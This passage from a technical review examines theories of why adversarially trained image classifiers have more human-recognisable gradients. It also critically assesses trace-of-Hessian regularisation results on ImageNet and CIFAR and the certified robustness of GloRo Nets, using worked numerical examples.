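Tests that change the image deserve more weight on the narrower question of whether a network depends on the object or its context, because they measure changes in the network's answers. Those that edit the background also avoid the main weakness of pixel noise. Wang's comparison is good evidence that adversarial training makes attributions fall more heavily inside the object's box. Without a test that alters the object or background for the same four networks, it does not establish that their decisions depend more on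 the object.

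## Theory: why robustness and alignment might go together, and when they separate

The surveys leave open why adversarial training makes a network's gradients look more meaningful, and whether it also makes the network use the features people use. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain the link between robustness and alignment. Each relies on assumptions about the data or the network, and the link may not hold when those assumptions fail.

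### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

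The first feature is fairly reliable. The others are almost pure noise, but each leans towards the label by a small amount $\eta$.

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the first feature.

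An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ and cuts the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack barely affects the first feature, which is always close to +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ against an attacker who can change each feature by at least $2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$.

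| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The first feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all examples, so it gets at least four fifths of this 5% right, which it can do only by following the weak features. The attack reverses the weak features in every example. The 95% of examples whose first feature is right then look exactly like clean examples of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, so it labels at most a fifth of that 95% correctly, or 19% of all examples.

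More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training method matters. When the weak features are slightly stronger, standard training of a type of linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both accuracies.

On real images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. The theory explains this reduction if real images also contain many weak but useful patterns, as experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

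The main objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, which is impossible in the toy task. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on such patterns for some of their accuracy.

### Shared insensitivity

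Tsipras and colleagues expect robustness to bring networks closer to human vision because people also ignore small changes to pixel values. As evidence, they show that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features, whereas those of standard networks look like noise. They also perturbed images far beyond the training limits, with an L2 size of up to 40 on Restricted ImageNet, where the limit was 1. The perturbed images for robust networks often looked like another class, while those for standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals. The team judged the images by eye and described the experiments as exploratory.

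A classifier and a person can ignore the same small changes and still rely on different features. The toy task doesn't require the reliable feature to be one that a person would use. For example, if 95% of the cats in a collection lie on large, bright blankets, the blanket could be $x_1$ and faint details of the fur could be the weak features, in which case a robust classifier would use the blanket.

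### Gradients that change slowly

Wang explains the appearance of robust gradients by how quickly they change from one image to the next. Suppose that for every image $x'$ within a certain distance of $x$, the saliency maps satisfy

$$\|A_S(x')-A_S(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x'-x\|$$

A small $\lambda$ means that the gradient changes slowly. If $x'$ is the nearest point on the decision boundary, and $n$ is the gradient there, which Wang takes as the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it), then

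$$\|n-A_S(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

The second inequality is the first applied to the boundary point. The argument therefore depends on whether robust networks have a small enough $\lambda$, and Wang cites earlier work on this that links robust predictions to stable attributions. But robustness also moves the boundary further away. Wang's searches found it nearly five times as far for a ResNet50 trained against L2 perturbations as for a standard one, so $\lambda$ must shrink by the same factor just to keep the limit the same.

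Wang also considers randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. He proves that, for a single layer of ReLU units, the smoothed network's saliency maps for two inputs with the same label differ by at most an amount that shrinks as the noise increases.

For example, the gradient of a ReLU unit, $\max(x,0)$, is 0 at $x=-0.5$ and 1 at $x=0.5$, a difference of 1. If we add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$ and average the output over that noise, the gradient of the average is the probability that $x$ plus the noise is positive.

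| Noise, $\sigma$ | Gradient at −0.5 | Gradient at 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With still more noise, both gradients approach 0.5. They then agree almost perfectly, but only because the unit responds nearly the same way everywhere. Wang expects a similar result for deeper networks but doesn't derive one, so he relies on measurements for those.

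### Do smaller gradients explain the measured distances?

Wang measured the L2 distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest boundary point and found it much smaller for robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 59.96 for a standard ResNet50 and 1.23 for a robust one, a larger drop than on ImageNet.

Shorter gradients alone could produce such drops. Dividing all of a network's class scores by 20 leaves every predicted label and decision boundary unchanged but divides every gradient by 20. The standard ImageNet network's distance would then fall from 8.48 to 0.42, close to the 0.41 of the network trained at L2 radius 3, even though the two gradients would agree no better than before.

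There is also good reason to expect adversarial training to shorten gradients. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, approximate the loss near an image by a straight line, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a perturbation limit of 0.1, an L2 attack raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and an L∞ attack raises it by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. L2 training penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, and Wang's distance also uses Euclidean length. This may be why his L2 network has the shortest distances on ImageNet, and Wang suggests a similar explanation. His maps show the gradient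 of a class score rather than of the loss, but the two are closely related.

Wang's second measurement, the distance between integrated gradients and BIG, is a partial check on whether training only divides all the class scores by a constant. If it did, both distances would fall by the same factor.

| Robust ResNet50 | Fall in distance, saliency map and its boundary version | Fall in distance, integrated gradients and BIG |
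|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L2 radius 3 | 21 times | 25 times |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit 4/255 | 3.8 times | 9.8 times |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit 8/255 | 5.3 times | 12 times |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 49 times | 11 times |

The factors are similar for the ImageNet network trained at L2 radius 3, so uniform shrinkage of the gradients could explain most of its result. In the other rows, the factors differ too much for uniform shrinkage to be the whole explanation, but the gradients may have shrunk by different amounts at the image, at the boundary and along the path from black. The distances are compatible with Wang's theory, but they are weak evidence that the gradients came to point in more similar directions.

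Even if the theory is right, it shows only that slowly changing gradients make a saliency map more faithful to the classifier, whatever features the classifier uses. For example, suppose the toy network from the introduction, whose cat score depends mostly on the blanket, answers "cat" when the score exceeds a threshold. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so $\lambda$ is zero and the saliency map is exactly perpendicular to the decision boundary, but the map still highlights mainly the blanket.

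### Smoothness plus a boundary that separates the classes

Helland and VanHoudnos propose that recognisable gradients need two things, which correspond to the two terms in their approximation. The ordinary loss positions the boundary between the classes. The gradient penalty makes the network's output smooth, which helps an attack move towards typical examples of a class without getting stuck. They derive a similar pair of terms for TRADES, where the penalty covers the gradients of all the class probabilities.

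To test the idea, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Then, starting from random noise, they changed the pixels over 2,048 steps to raise each network's score for a chosen class, without limiting the total change.

| Training | Appearance of the resulting images |
|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation, which smooths the output but gives little robustness | Some patterns, but the class is usually unclear |
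| Penalty on the loss gradient | Recognisable parts, such as tyres or antlers |
| Adversarial training | Often recognisable as the class |
| TRADES, ordinary penalty | Less recognisable than with adversarial training |
| TRADES, extremely large penalty | Unrecognisable |

The last network labelled every image "ship". No perturbation could change its answer, so it was perfectly robust, but its gradients were close to zero and carried no useful information. The ordinary TRADES network was the most robust of the useful networks but did not produce the most recognisable images, so recognisability doesn't simply increase with robustness.

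The distilled network fits the theory less neatly. Its output was smooth and it had learned to separate the classes, so it seems to have had both ingredients, yet its images were hard to recognise. Helland and VanHoudnos say its boundary lacked the orientation that adversarial training produces. They didn't measure that orientation separately, so this part of the explanation is difficult to test. They also relied on their own judgement of the images as evidence.

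They prefer the term "human-recognisable" to "interpretable" because they doubt that such images explain a network's decisions. One of their examples supports this doubt. When they changed images towards the class "horse", a rider often appeared as well, which people can easily recognise even though it isn't part of the horse. About 20% of the horse pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set include a rider.

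### Smoothing without adversarial training

If smoothness is responsible, other ways of producing it should also lead to recognisable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with random noise added. They changed images to raise the smoothed network's score for a target class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step and limiting the L2 change to 40.

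Attacking the smoothed classifier produced images that resembled the target class, as it did for an adversarially trained network, while attacking a standard network produced only noisy-looking images. This resemblance therefore doesn't require training on adversarial examples. When the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 1, the attack tended to produce a single object, and at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. More noise also makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate.

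Kaur and colleagues do not identify the cause. Their main comparison changes two things at once, since the network was trained on noisy images and its output was averaged over noisy copies. The averaging also makes the gradients harder to interpret. They are the smoothed classifier's true gradients, but the same calculation on an unsmoothed classifier would be SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages away noise. A clear gradient image is therefore evidence only about the smoothed classifier, and the original network may respond to different features.

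### Sensitivity away from natural images

Srinivas and colleagues give a more specific account of what robustness removes. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and researchers model that part as a curved surface called the data manifold. A small change to an image can move it along this surface to another plausible image, or off the surface to something no camera would record.

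Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in real images, so the manifold is the line $x_1=x_2$. Compare two networks:

$$f_A=5x_1-3x_2\qquad\qquad f_B=x_1+x_2$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ give the same output on every real image, because both equal $2x_1$ when the pixels match. But the gradient of $f_A$ is (5, −3), which is the sum of (1, 1) along the manifold and (4, −4) off it. The off-manifold part makes up 32/34, or 94%, of the gradient's squared length. The gradient of $f_B$ is (1, 1), which lies entirely along the manifold.

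Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of its squared gradient that lies off the manifold. A network is therefore much more robust off the manifold than along it exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the manifold.

This may explain why ordinary robustness methods could improve gradients even though they treat all directions alike. The squared gradient length is 2 for $f_B$ and 34 for $f_A$, so a penalty on it favours $f_B$, and choosing $f_B$ doesn't change any output on real images. Reducing sensitivity along the manifold is harder because the network can't distinguish the classes without some of it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expect training to remove off-manifold sensitivity first, but they don't prove this for deep networks.

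They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks trained by gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, estimated which directions lay along the manifold. The results were similar for all three methods and fell into three regimes as the strength of the robustness training increased:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
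|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Most similar to the diffusion model's estimate |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Less similar again |

"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for the data. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels also lost both accuracy and gradient similarity when robustness training became too strong. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network shouldn't be more robust than the best possible classifier, and they criticise robustness benchmarks for not distinguishing between the two kinds of sensitivity.

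Their account and the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues make different predictions about how much accuracy a classifier loses by becoming robust. The weak features in the toy task carry real information about the label, so a classifier loses accuracy as soon as it stops using them. A network can lose off-manifold sensitivity without becoming less accurate, because that sensitivity carries no information about real images. Real networks probably have both weak features and off-manifold sensitivity, so the first gains in robustness would reduce accuracy less than later ones.

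### Does the manifold lead to the object?

A gradient can lie along the data manifold and still highlight the background, because real photographs include backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, the distractor, are unrelated to the label. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie only on the signal, and they hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie only on the signal.

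The result implies a focus on the object only if the background is unrelated to the class. If cats appear on blankets more often than dogs do, the blanket helps predict the label, so it is part of the signal and the best classifier for that dataset would use it. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, because its backgrounds are related to the labels. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is probably such a dataset, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that robust ImageNet networks will rely less on backgrounds.

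Their experiments also give stronger evidence that gradients resemble natural images than that gradients distinguish signal from distractor. The comparison with the diffusion model tests only the resemblance. The MNIST test with the letter "A" is the only one that separates signal from distractor, and the researchers had deliberately made the letter irrelevant in that test.

### When robustness hides changes people notice

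Strong robustness can also make a network ignore changes that matter to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as a perturbation that changes the label people give but not the network's label. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

The trade-off appears when the measure of perturbation size does not match human judgement. Suppose a picture of a 3 is at distance 10 from a picture people call a 5, and at distance 15 from another picture they call a 3. A network that is robust up to distance 8 may still misclassify the second 3. Extending its robustness to 15 would fix that, but would also make it classify the 5 as a 3. No single radius rules out both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without such mismatches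 is as hard as solving the classification task.

They demonstrated the problem on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an automated attack searched for a training image of a different class that resembled the digit after small shifts and rotations, then used that image to alter the digit within a set limit. In some trials, people altered the digits by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label.

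| L∞ limit, pixel values from 0 to 1 | Automated attack | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even for pictures that had become different digits. Certified accuracy measures agreement with people only if no perturbation within the limit changes the human label.

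A limit of 0.4, or 102/255, is around 25 times the 4/255 used for the robust networks in Wang's survey. Changing the class of a photograph also usually takes a large perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the main object with a fruit in two ImageNet examples, which took L2 changes of 19 and 22, far above the radius of 3 used to train Wang's L2 network. They argue that the trade-off will affect complex photographs once networks become robust enough, but it is unlikely to explain the behaviour of current ImageNet networks.

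The effect may start before a network's radius includes pictures of another class. On MNIST, even networks trained for L∞ limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly-robust" features, which predict the labels in a dataset and resist perturbation but don't define the class for people. The blanket in the earlier example would be such a feature.

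### When robustness increases reliance on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, whose survey found that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, also analysed linear regression mathematically. Their model had core features, which define the task, and spurious features, which tend to occur with the core ones. Training against L1 or L2 perturbations increased reliance on the spurious features, while training against L∞ perturbations did so only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

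A simplified example shows why the type of perturbation matters. The target $y$ is +1 or −1. The core feature always equals $y$, and the spurious feature equals $y$ in 90% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. Ordinary training would put all the weight on the core feature, with no error. For comparison, another model puts a weight of 0.8 on the core feature and 0.2 on the spurious one.

An L2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, which is smaller when the features share the weight. An L∞ attack can move it by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. Sharing the weight doesn't change this sum unless the spurious feature is larger and so needs less weight for the same effect. In the last row of the table, the spurious feature is three times as large, so its weight is a third of 0.2.

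| Attack of size 0.5 | Scale of the spurious feature | Mean squared error, core feature only | Mean squared error, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.016 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.306 |
| L∞ | 3 | 0.25 | 0.238 |

Under the L2 attack, and under the L∞ attack with a large spurious feature, sharing the weight between the core and spurious features lowers the error. Adversarial training would therefore use the spurious feature even though a perfect core feature is available. This raises the error when the background changes. If the spurious feature always had the wrong sign, the shared weights would predict $0.6y$ instead of $y$ on unperturbed examples.

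Deep networks are not linear, but the example agrees with the survey's finding that background reliance rose more after L2 training than after L∞ training. The example also depends on the spurious feature being informative during training. If that feature matched the target only half the time, sharing the weight would raise the error under the L2 attack from 0.25 to 0.41, so adversarial training would not put weight on it.

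## Training experiments that target robustness

Wang found that adversarially trained networks have higher locality than standard ones, which led him to look for better ways to make networks robust. Trace-of-Hessian (TrH) regularisation adds a penalty to adversarial training, or to its variant TRADES, to raise accuracy under attack. Globally robust networks (GloRo Nets) include a calculation that can prove that no perturbation of a stated size changes an individual image's label. Neither method uses boxes, human importance maps or attributions during training, so any improvement in feature alignment would be a by-product of robustness.

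### How TRADES balances accuracy and consistency

Adversarial training computes its loss on perturbed images only. TRADES computes the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty if a perturbation changes the network's output:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\lambda_t\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$, which is zero if the perturbation leaves the class probabilities unchanged and grows as the perturbed probabilities move away from the original ones. $\lambda_t$ is the weight on this consistency term.

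For example, suppose there are two classes, and compare two invented networks on one image and its worst perturbation.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class, clean image | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of correct class, perturbed image | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES loss, weight 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| TRADES loss, weight 6 | 1.46 | 0.51 |

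Adversarial training gives both networks the same loss because they give the same output on the perturbed image. TRADES gives A the lower loss at a weight of 1 and B the lower loss at a weight of 6, although B is less sure of the clean image. Two networks trained with TRADES are therefore comparable only if they were trained with the same weight. Wang used a weight of 6 in his main experiments and says it strongly favours robustness over clean accuracy.

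### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice and colleagues reported that adversarial training and TRADES can overfit severely. The networks resist attacks on training images much better than attacks on test images, and this gap is larger than the corresponding gap in clean accuracy. Common remedies include stopping training early, penalising large weights and adding synthetic images. Wang compared TrH with three others:

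- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses a running average of the weights from successive training steps.
- Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, and trains the network to withstand it.
- Second-order statistics (S2O) penalises correlations between weights.

### From a bound on the test loss to a penalty

TrH comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how badly a network can do on new data given how it does on the training set. The theory applies to networks whose weights $\theta$ come at random from a distribution $Q$. One version of the bound states that, with high probability over the choice of training set,

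$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta)]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+C$$

Here $R$ is the average loss under attack on new data, and $\hat R$ is the same loss on the training set. The distribution $P$ over weights is chosen before training, $\beta$ is a constant, usually larger for larger training sets, and $C$ does not depend on $Q$. The bound is low if networks drawn from $Q$ have low loss under attack on the training set and $Q$ is close to $P$.

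Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, chose this version because they could minimise it with a formula. AWP and S2O rely on a version with a square root, which is much harder to minimise. Taking $P$ and $Q$ to be normal distributions, with $P$ centred on zero and having variance $\sigma_0^2$, the researchers reduced the problem to minimising approximately

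$$\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\theta\hat R(\theta)\big)$$

The middle term is a penalty on large weights. The last term contains the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures the total curvature of the loss.

Random changes to the weights raise the average loss more where the loss curves sharply. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and a loss of $3w^2$. Adding noise of variance 0.01 to the best weight, $w = 0$, raises the average loss from 0 to 0.03, which is half the variance times the second derivative, 6. With a loss of $300w^2$, the same noise raises it to 3. TrH favours flatter minima.

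The bound covers an average over random networks, but a user runs only one. Wang argues that with a large training set the best $Q$ is so narrow that its centre can stand in for the rest. This fits poorly with another step in his derivation. For a weight whose loss has second derivative $h$, let $u=\beta\sigma_0^2h$. The best variance is $\sigma_0^2/(1+u)$, and the derivation replaces $\log(1+u)$ with $u$:

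| $u$ | Best variance, as a share of $\sigma_0^2$ | $\log(1+u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.6 |

Replacing $\log(1+u)$ with $u$ is accurate when $Q$ is nearly as broad as $P$, but overstates the term about twentyfold when $Q$ is narrow. Since $\log(1+u)$ never exceeds $u$, the result is still an upper limit, but a loose one, so minimising the formula does not exactly minimise the bound. The theory is a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence for using it has to come from the experiments.

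### Penalising only the top layer

Computing the full Hessian of a large network is infeasible, and Wang and colleagues found random estimates of its trace too noisy for training. They therefore penalised the trace only for the top layer, where it has an exact formula.

Let $z$ be the output of the second-to-last layer. The top layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the entries of $z$. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight connecting $z_j$ to class $k$ is $z_j(p_k-y_k)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again gives $z_j^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$, and adding this up over all the weights gives

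$$\mathrm{Tr}=\|z\|_2^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

In adversarial training, $z$ and $p$ are computed from the perturbed image. With TRADES, the total penalty is the penalty for the clean image plus $\lambda_t$ times the penalty for the perturbed image.

Suppose the squared length of $z$ is 100 and there are three classes. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is 100 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 46. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it falls to 3.9. Wang got his best ImageNet results by multiplying the penalty by 0.0005, so these values would add 0.023 and 0.002 to the loss.

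The correct label no longer appears in the formula, so a network that gives 0.98 to the wrong class gets the same penalty of 3.9, and only the cross-entropy pushes it towards the right answer. The formula also doesn't depend on where in the picture the evidence lies. A network that confidently predicts "cat" because of the blanket gets the same penalty as one that predicts it just as confidently because of the face.

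The penalty can also fall without changing the network's output. Halving $z$ and doubling the top layer's weights leaves every class score the same but cuts the penalty from 46 to 11.5. The separate penalty on large weights discourages this but does not prevent it.

Wang tested whether penalising only the top layer also flattens the rest of the network. He trained a three-layer network on 500 points from Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. After about 60 passes through the data, the top-layer penalty had reduced the trace for the whole network almost as much as a penalty on every layer, with a coefficient ten times as large to make up for the missing layers. He also proved that, in a feed-forward ReLU network, the largest curvature term in one layer limits the corresponding term in the layer below. The theorem does not cover the vision transformers in his main experiments.

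### Results on ImageNet

Wang took transformers already trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs, and trained them further on ImageNet. The table gives his results for ViT-L16, a large vision transformer, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. All the TRADES results except the last use a weight of 6.

| Added method | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
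|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 44.1% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| SWA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| S2O | 75.4% | 46.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| AWP | 74.5% | 44.0% | 68.5% | 43.2% |
| TrH | 75.8% | 48.8% | 70.1% | 48.9% |
| TrH, TRADES weight 1 | – | – | 78.7% | 46.7% |

Adding TrH to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 4.7 points and left clean accuracy about the same. Adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.7. The other additions to TRADES also lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 9 points, so the drop is not specific to TrH. The plain TRADES network is unusual for one trained with a weight of 6, because it has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the adversarially trained network.

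The network trained with TrH and a TRADES weight of 1 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the one trained with plain TRADES and a weight of 6. Wang does not report TRADES with a weight of 1 and no TrH, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from TrH and how much from the change in weight. Compared with adversarial training plus TrH, TRADES plus TrH had 2.9 points higher clean accuracy and 2.1 points lower robust accuracy.

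The same pattern appears in two other networks and under L2 attacks. ViT-B16 is a smaller transformer, and Hybrid-L16 puts convolutional layers in front of a large transformer. The table shows the change in percentage points after adding TrH, with a TRADES weight of 6.

| Network and limit | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
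| ViT-B16, L∞ 4/255 | −0.9 | +3.2 | −3.9 | +2.6 |
| ViT-B16, L2 3.0 | +0.6 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +1.9 |
| ViT-L16, L∞ 4/255 | +0.4 | +4.7 | −7.7 | +8.0 |
| ViT-L16, L2 3.0 | +0.3 | +3.5 | −8.2 | +5.8 |
| Hybrid-L16, L∞ 4/255 | +2.4 | +5.5 | −3.6 | +8.1 |
| Hybrid-L16, L2 3.0 | +2.2 | +5.3 | −4.7 | +7.0 |

Adding TrH raised robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons. It raised clean accuracy in five of the six comparisons with adversarial training, but lowered it in all six with TRADES.

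Wang estimates the standard error on ImageNet at about 0.2 points, far smaller than these gains in robust accuracy. That estimate accounts for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. He also tuned TrH more than the other methods, searching seven penalty strengths and three schedules for increasing the penalty during training. He searched five strengths for AWP and used fixed settings from earlier work for SWA and S2O. More tuning of the other methods might have narrowed their gap with TrH.

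His robust accuracies come from two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. TrH rewards confident outputs, and the cross-entropy of a very confident network can have tiny gradients, which makes attacks that use this loss less effective. The second attack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores, which reduces this risk. Attacks that use no gradients would be a further check.

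The results also do not show that TrH works by reducing overfitting. Wang reports robust accuracy on test images but not on training images, so both accuracies could have risen while the gap between them, which motivated the method, stayed the same.

### The cost of robust training and the cost of TrH

Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from making the network robust in the first place. The figures for ViT-B16 show this loss separately from the rest, with robust accuracy measured at an L∞ limit of 4/255.

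| Training of ViT-B16 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.1% | Almost 0% |
| Adversarial | 72.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial with TrH | 71.3% | 42.2% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about nine points, and TrH lowers it by about one more. The nine-point figure is only a rough estimate, because the standard network comes from Wang's locality survey and its training differed in other ways. TrH adds robustness with little or no further loss of accuracy, but standard training is better for someone who needs only clean accuracy.

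The choice of baseline matters even among adversarially trained networks. The robust ViT-B16 in the locality survey, trained by Mao and colleagues, reached 43.04% at the same limit, about four points above Wang's adversarially trained ViT-B16 and slightly above Wang's version with TrH. Differences between two training recipes can therefore be as large as the benefit of the regulariser. TrH might also improve Mao and colleagues' network, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

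Moving from ViT-B16 to the larger ViT-L16 also helps. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 5.1, more than TrH added to the smaller network. But TrH needs much less extra compute. In Wang's timing test, TrH processed 5.2 images per second on each chip, compared with 5.5 for plain adversarial training, and used no more memory. AWP processed 3.7 and needed about a third more memory.

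### Smaller gains on CIFAR

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the benefit of TrH is hard to separate from chance. Wang treats differences below about one point on these datasets as insignificant. His main results cover two networks, two datasets and two training methods. In seven of the eight comparisons, TrH changed robust accuracy by 1.1 points or less, including one drop of 0.7 points.

The exception was Hybrid-L16 with TRADES on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 61.3% to 66.4% and robust accuracy from 30.6% to 34.1%. A version of AWP that perturbs only the top layer did almost as well, with 65.7% clean and 33.8% robust accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come from acting on the top layer alone, regardless of the penalty used. But on ImageNet, top-layer AWP raised the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-L16 only to 44.5%, compared with 48.8% for TrH.

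All the CIFAR networks also trained on a million synthetic images, which may have left less overfitting for TrH to correct.

### Proving that a label cannot change

A stronger attack could still lower any of these robust accuracies. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino et al., 2021) introduces GloRo Nets, which avoid this problem by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change. If the difference between two class scores has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, moving the image by an L2 distance of $r$ changes that difference by at most $Kr$.

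Suppose the highest class score leads the next by a margin of 2.0, the constant is 10 and the radius is 0.141. A perturbation of that size can reduce the margin by at most 1.41, so the winning class stays at least 0.59 ahead. If the constant is the same for every rival class, the label cannot change within a radius of 0.2. With a margin of 1.0, the label is not guaranteed at a radius of 0.141, though it might still hold.

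A GloRo Net builds this check into its output. If $j$ is the highest-scoring class, it computes a score for an extra class, written $\perp$:

$$f_\perp(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\big[f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ji}\big]$$

The network returns $j$ if $f_j(x)\ge f_\perp(x)$, and otherwise it abstains. In the example, class scores of 5.0 and 3.0 give $f_\perp=4.41$, so the network returns the class that scored 5.0.

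The constant is the product of the individual layers' constants. It holds for every possible image, so it needs computing only once, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every change as it was, so the true constant is 1.

Training can make the product a much tighter limit on how fast the output can change. Wang searched for pairs of inputs that made the output change as fast as possible, then compared that rate with the calculated limit.

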